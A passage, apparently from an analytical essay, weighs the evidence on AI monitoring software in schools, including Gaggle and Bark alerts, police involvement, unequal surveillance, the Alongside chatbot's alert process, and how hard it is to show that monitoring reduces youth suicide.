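Mental health alerts can involve the police too. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them led to involuntary hospitalisation. Supporters could reasonably see children in serious danger whom adults might have missed. Critics could as reasonably see police taking frightened children to hospital against their will. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember this as traumatic. No one has published what happened to the children afterwards, so we can't tell from these figures which view is right.

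Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so 500 alerts over four years is about one a year for every 800 pupils. In Vancouver, software from the same company flagged one pupil in ten in a single year. The share of children in danger can't plausibly differ that much between the two districts. Polk's safety programme may have received only the most serious alerts, or the districts may have used very different settings. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many children need help.

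University students have also been arrested. In one case reported by Education Week (2019), the monitoring company Social Sentinel flagged a student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot his professor over an early exam. The student said he meant no harm. Margolis, who defended the company in the article, cited the case as an example of what monitoring catches and argued that it was unfair to focus on false positives. Nobody can tell whether the arrest was a success or a mistake without knowing whether the student was joking.

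### Who gets watched most

A pupil whose only computer belongs to the school can't do much to avoid monitoring that runs at night and at weekends, while a richer classmate can write to friends on her own laptop. O'Daffer and colleagues conclude that pupils with only school devices are more heavily watched, and this would be true even if the software were perfectly accurate.

The software may also affect groups differently. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned in January 2025 that biased programs could misjudge the risk for some groups, and that LGBTQ pupils might have to reveal their identity to relatives or staff after an alert. Schools already discipline pupils of colour more, so an alert that leads to police involvement could do them more lasting damage. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports experts' warnings that the programs tend to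 flag some groups more than others.

These risks are serious, but outsiders can't easily measure them because companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, let alone rates for different groups. A school could check in an afternoon whether false alarm rates in its own alerts differ between groups.

### A school chatbot that alerts staff

Some classroom assistants are designed for adults to oversee, such as Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, which lets teachers read pupils' chats. Schools also buy a chatbot called Alongside to support pupils' well-being. It keeps chats confidential but tells pupils about exceptions for harm to themselves or others, abuse and harassment. This policy is similar to that of the doctor in the 1997 trial who promised confidentiality with exceptions.

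*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when the program's software detects possible danger. The chatbot says it is concerned and asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If she says no, a member of the company's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours. If she says yes and confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how serious it is, directs her to a crisis line and helps her write a safety plan. At the same time, school staff get an email and a text message with the details.

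Asking the pupil is a good way to remove false alarms with little effort, and it gives her some control. But it depends on her honesty, and a pupil who denies being in danger might wait a whole day before anyone checks. The school also needs someone to read the message, even on a Saturday night.

The study followed pupils at five schools in Texas and New Mexico in 2024. After one month, distress had fallen slightly among the 43 pupils compared, who were a small fraction of those who used the app. After three months there was no clear overall improvement. The study had no comparison group, so the early fall could have happened without the app. Some of its authors work for Alongside.

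It also did not test whether the warning about exceptions discouraged anyone. About 55% of pupils agreed to share anonymous data with the researchers, which suggests that many were cautious even when no one would see their names. A trial that randomly varied the wording of the warning, as Ford and colleagues varied the doctor's, would be a far better test of whether alerts silence people.

### Whether fewer students die or are hurt

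The Independent reported that no independent study has shown that school monitoring reduces suicide or violence. A 2023 RAND report found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, argued that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. No study has shown that monitoring an AI assistant reduces deaths or injuries, either.

Even so, RAND thought the software could be useful, according to K-12 Dive, and officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Software can also be very quick. At a school in Florida, a program called Lightspeed Alert picked up a threat against a teacher that two pupils had typed and then deleted. A student journalist told Lurye that staff or police took the pupils away about five minutes later.

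Supporters also have survey evidence. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* reproduces a summary of an EdWeek survey in which 96% of Gaggle users said it helped protect pupils from suicide or self-harm. Users also estimated how many suicides the software had prevented. Their experience deserves some weight, because they see what happens after an alert. But they chose or run the product, and they can't know which of the pupils they helped would otherwise have died, since most people who think about suicide do not kill themselves.

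Another argument for monitoring is that warning signs may appear online well before a crisis. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* looked for such signs in data from Bark, a company that gives schools free monitoring software. Even a strong link between these signs and later suicide-related behavior would show only that software could find pupils at risk, not that its alerts prevented deaths.

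Evidence is missing on more than deaths. RAND researchers wrote in Time that no studies had examined how many at-risk pupils the programs failed to flag, and that nobody had documented how schools and police responded or whether the pupils got care.

The effect of monitoring on suicide is hard to measure partly because suicide is rare. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year. A district the size of Vancouver's, with about 22,000 pupils, would expect around two deaths a year. If monitoring prevented one in five, it would save a life roughly every two or three years, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. Researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million pupils with the software and as many without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

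A study on that scale is possible, since Bark's tools already covered more than five million children when researchers used its data. Researchers could compare districts that bought software in different years, much as Edwards compared states. They would need to take care with districts that bought it straight after a suicide, because deaths there would probably fall the next year even if the software did nothing. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common than suicides, so a study of those visits would need far fewer pupils. It could also show whether alerts were sending children to hospital unnecessarily.
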